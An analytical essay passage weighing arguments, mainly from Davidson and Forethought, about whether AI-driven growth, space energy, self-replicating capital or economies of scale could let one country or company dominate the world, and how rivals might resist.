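Using sunlight that nobody else wants isn't coercion, even if the leader gets there first. SpaceX operates more than half of all working satellites because it launched them before anyone else could, without threatening anyone. Conflict arises when a latecomer wants some of the space that the leader is using. On Earth, property lasts because courts and police protect it. In space, the leader would have to persuade the others to recognise its claim, which would make its dominance depend on their consent. Otherwise, it would have to be ready to destroy their solar collectors, which is a threat of force even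 if nobody ever tests it.

The energy would also be a kind of weapon. Collectors that caught nearly all the sun's light would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, and whoever controlled the collectors could close it. In Pettit's terms, that owner would dominate everyone on Earth from then on, even if the owner were kind.

Other countries would probably anticipate this. Davidson suggests the leader might reassure them with a credible commitment to respect their sovereignty. They might accept, since they would keep everything they have now. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether followers could buy their way into space later, for the same reasons they disagree about access to the leader's AI.

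### A single company

Davidson also considers whether one company could do all this. In Forethought's appendix, the company first gets a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and buying most of the world's chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental work but own few factories. It would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

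It can't buy that much. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output, so even $1 trillion a year would barely make a difference. The company has to build machines that build more machines. If it starts with $1 trillion of them and they double every month for nine months, it ends with

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

which is more than the rest of the world has. The next table varies his assumptions. The last two rows use the figures he later thought most plausible, a six-month lead and $250 billion of starting capital.

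| Starting capital | Lead | Doubling time | Capital at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 month | $512 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 2 months | $23 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 year | $1.7 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 1 month | $16 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 1 month at first, then faster | Could pass $400 trillion |

Davidson originally bet against monthly doublings because they are much faster than his estimate of about one doubling a year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast episode with the physicist Damon Binder, gives a similar estimate to Davidson's. Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how quickly an economy could copy itself if labor were free.

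In the comments, Davidson decided that he had assumed the decisive race for physical capital would start too early. It starts only when the company's AI is no longer much better than everyone else's, because the rest of the world can then use equally good AI with far more factories. Until then, the company can keep inventing better robots, so its stock of machines could be growing much faster by that point than it was just after AGI. He now considers the scenario more plausible than he first did but would still bet against it.

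The last row depends on how much "faster" means. One commenter suggested that the pace of growth might double with every three doublings of capital. In that case, $250 billion would pass $400 trillion in about four months. At a constant pace of one doubling a month, it would reach only 4 percent of that amount. Nobody has evidence about robots that double in a month, let alone how quickly their growth would speed up, so we can't use the calculation to judge which pace is more likely.

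The company would also need land, minerals and power on a scale that every government would notice, and it has no territory of its own. In the last month of the original example, it builds $256 trillion of machines, about two and a half times what the world now produces in a year. Davidson expects the company to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government reliant on its services. But if Leicht is right about Fable 5, the American government has already restricted an AI company's sales over something much smaller.

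A company might instead gain influence over the government. Kokotajlo imagines the leading company proposing that the country pool its computing power in one project to beat China, with its own managers in charge. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration, describes a future in which elections continue and voters are happy because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe. Either route would give the company a state's army and its power to tax and regulate, without a coup. The company would then be dominant at home, but the country it controlled would face the same obstacles abroad as any other.

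### Economies of scale

Companies stop growing partly because large organisations are hard to run. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to coordinate, and a hundred people form 4,950. Managers also have to watch for staff who pursue their own interests. Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AGI would remove most of these problems. If every worker were an AI loyal to the chief executive, a company could grow far beyond the size at which a human one becomes unmanageable.

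Growing would also be profitable. Suppose a monopoly chipmaker sells to a monopoly data-centre company, and each adds its own markup. If sales equal 100 minus the price and there are no production costs, customers pay 75 and buy 25 units. If the companies merge, the price falls to 50, sales double, and total profit rises by a third. Human firms often forgo such gains because the merged company would be too hard for people to manage. Dai thinks some countries might therefore put their entire economies under one AGI and outcompete those that refused.

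Hadshar gives several reasons for doubt in the discussion of her *New 80k problem profile*. Many specialised AI systems might do better than copies of a single system, which could be less inventive and make the same mistake everywhere at once. She also argues that economies of scale wouldn't make one country dominant unless it had much better AI as well, because if many countries had similar AI, they could all reorganise in the same way.

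That last reply is mostly right, but it doesn't account for willingness. A dictatorship might hand its economy to one AI while democracies with equally good AI refused to. If Dai's argument is right, the dictatorship would then have an advantage that its rivals could copy at any time but might not want to. Nationalizing every private company would also usually require force at home.

A commenter on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* extends the idea beyond a single firm. AIs from the same developer may trust each other more than they trust a competitor's AI, so each new customer would make that developer's AI more useful to the others. This would favour one supplier even if its AI were only slightly better. Britain's telegraph network was similar, in that customers joined because others had. They started building alternatives once Britain had used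 the network against them.

### Resistance

Other countries can organise against the leader before its power is secure. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation* calls the point at which an actor's power sustains itself "escape velocity", and argues that an actor becomes a hegemon if it gets there before the others recognise the threat and combine against it. Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all moved faster than their opponents at first, but lost once those opponents had time to combine. Even the United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side against Hitler. A coalition has plenty of time to form if the AI transition takes decades, but may not have enough if it takes months.

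The post offers early signs of resistance in AI, such as Meta starting a price war, large AI companies jointly supporting open-weight models, and the American government's disputes with Anthropic. The price war is weak evidence, because companies cut prices to win customers whether or not they fear a hegemon. The problem with the historical cases is that those coalitions formed against countries that were invading their neighbours. The political scientist Stephen Walt has argued that states unite against threats more than against power as such, which would explain why most rich countries allied with the United States after 1945. A leader that threatened nobody might therefore meet less resistance, but it would have to keep refraining from threats even when a smaller country refused to do what it wanted.

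#### Intervention and deterrence

In an exchange that Davidson posted under Forethought's essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, objected that Davidson had set military power aside. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both could respond with nuclear weapons. More growth wouldn't change that as long as their weapons could survive a first strike.

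Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this and gave two replies. First, a leader that controlled space would control nearly all of civilisation's future, even if a few countries on Earth stayed out of its reach. Second, a leader that far ahead would probably develop technology that could disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. The first reply changes what dominance means, since a country that can't be made to obey isn't dominated, even if another country controls space. The second describes a military capability. Using it would be an attack, and once the leader had it, any request it made could carry an implied threat.

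Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, another podcast episode, suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. This is presumably because output has doubled about every 30 years. By the same rule, Russia's total output today would put it nearly 120 years behind the United States, but its missiles are clearly not that far behind. The rule makes more sense for a lead that comes entirely from better technology.

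A rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to act first, by sabotaging the leader's data centres or even bombing them. The leader has a similar incentive, and Kokotajlo expects the first group with superintelligence to look for ways to slow its rivals before they catch up. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that a leader might preserve its monopoly through sabotage. But a leader that destroyed a competitor's computers would still be winning by force, even if it used software to do it.

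#### Who would be left out next?

An alliance that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay together. Forethought's essay describes a hypothetical group of 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

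Their fear wouldn't necessarily protect everyone, though. Two equal members are safe because neither can outvote the other. A group of three isn't safe, because two members can drop the third. A group of four is safe because it would take three members to drop the fourth, and none of them would join in knowing that one of the three would be dropped next. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe, but the sizes in between are not. So 64 of the original 100 could leave out the other 36 without fearing a further split. This assumes equal members who reason perfectly, but it shows that fear of a precedent can make the winning bloc larger without preventing one from forming.

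Real blocs have unequal members. The United States produces nearly half the output of the group it forms with its allies, so with only one or two large allies it could leave the rest behind. Its allies have some reason to worry about this, since the United States imposed tariffs on almost all of them in 2025.

Davidson gives four reasons why the fear might not stop a bloc. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group could use to exclude the others. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split. Or the winner might be a single country, whose government could stop half its economy from breaking away. He finds the reasons based on ideology and government power especially convincing.

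The government might lose its power to hold a country together. A commenter on the essay points out that governments have been able to resist rich elites because the population supported them. If a few people owned the AI that did all the work and the fighting, they might decide that they no longer needed the other citizens or the government. Stopping them would also take force, and after AGI the government might not have more force than they did.
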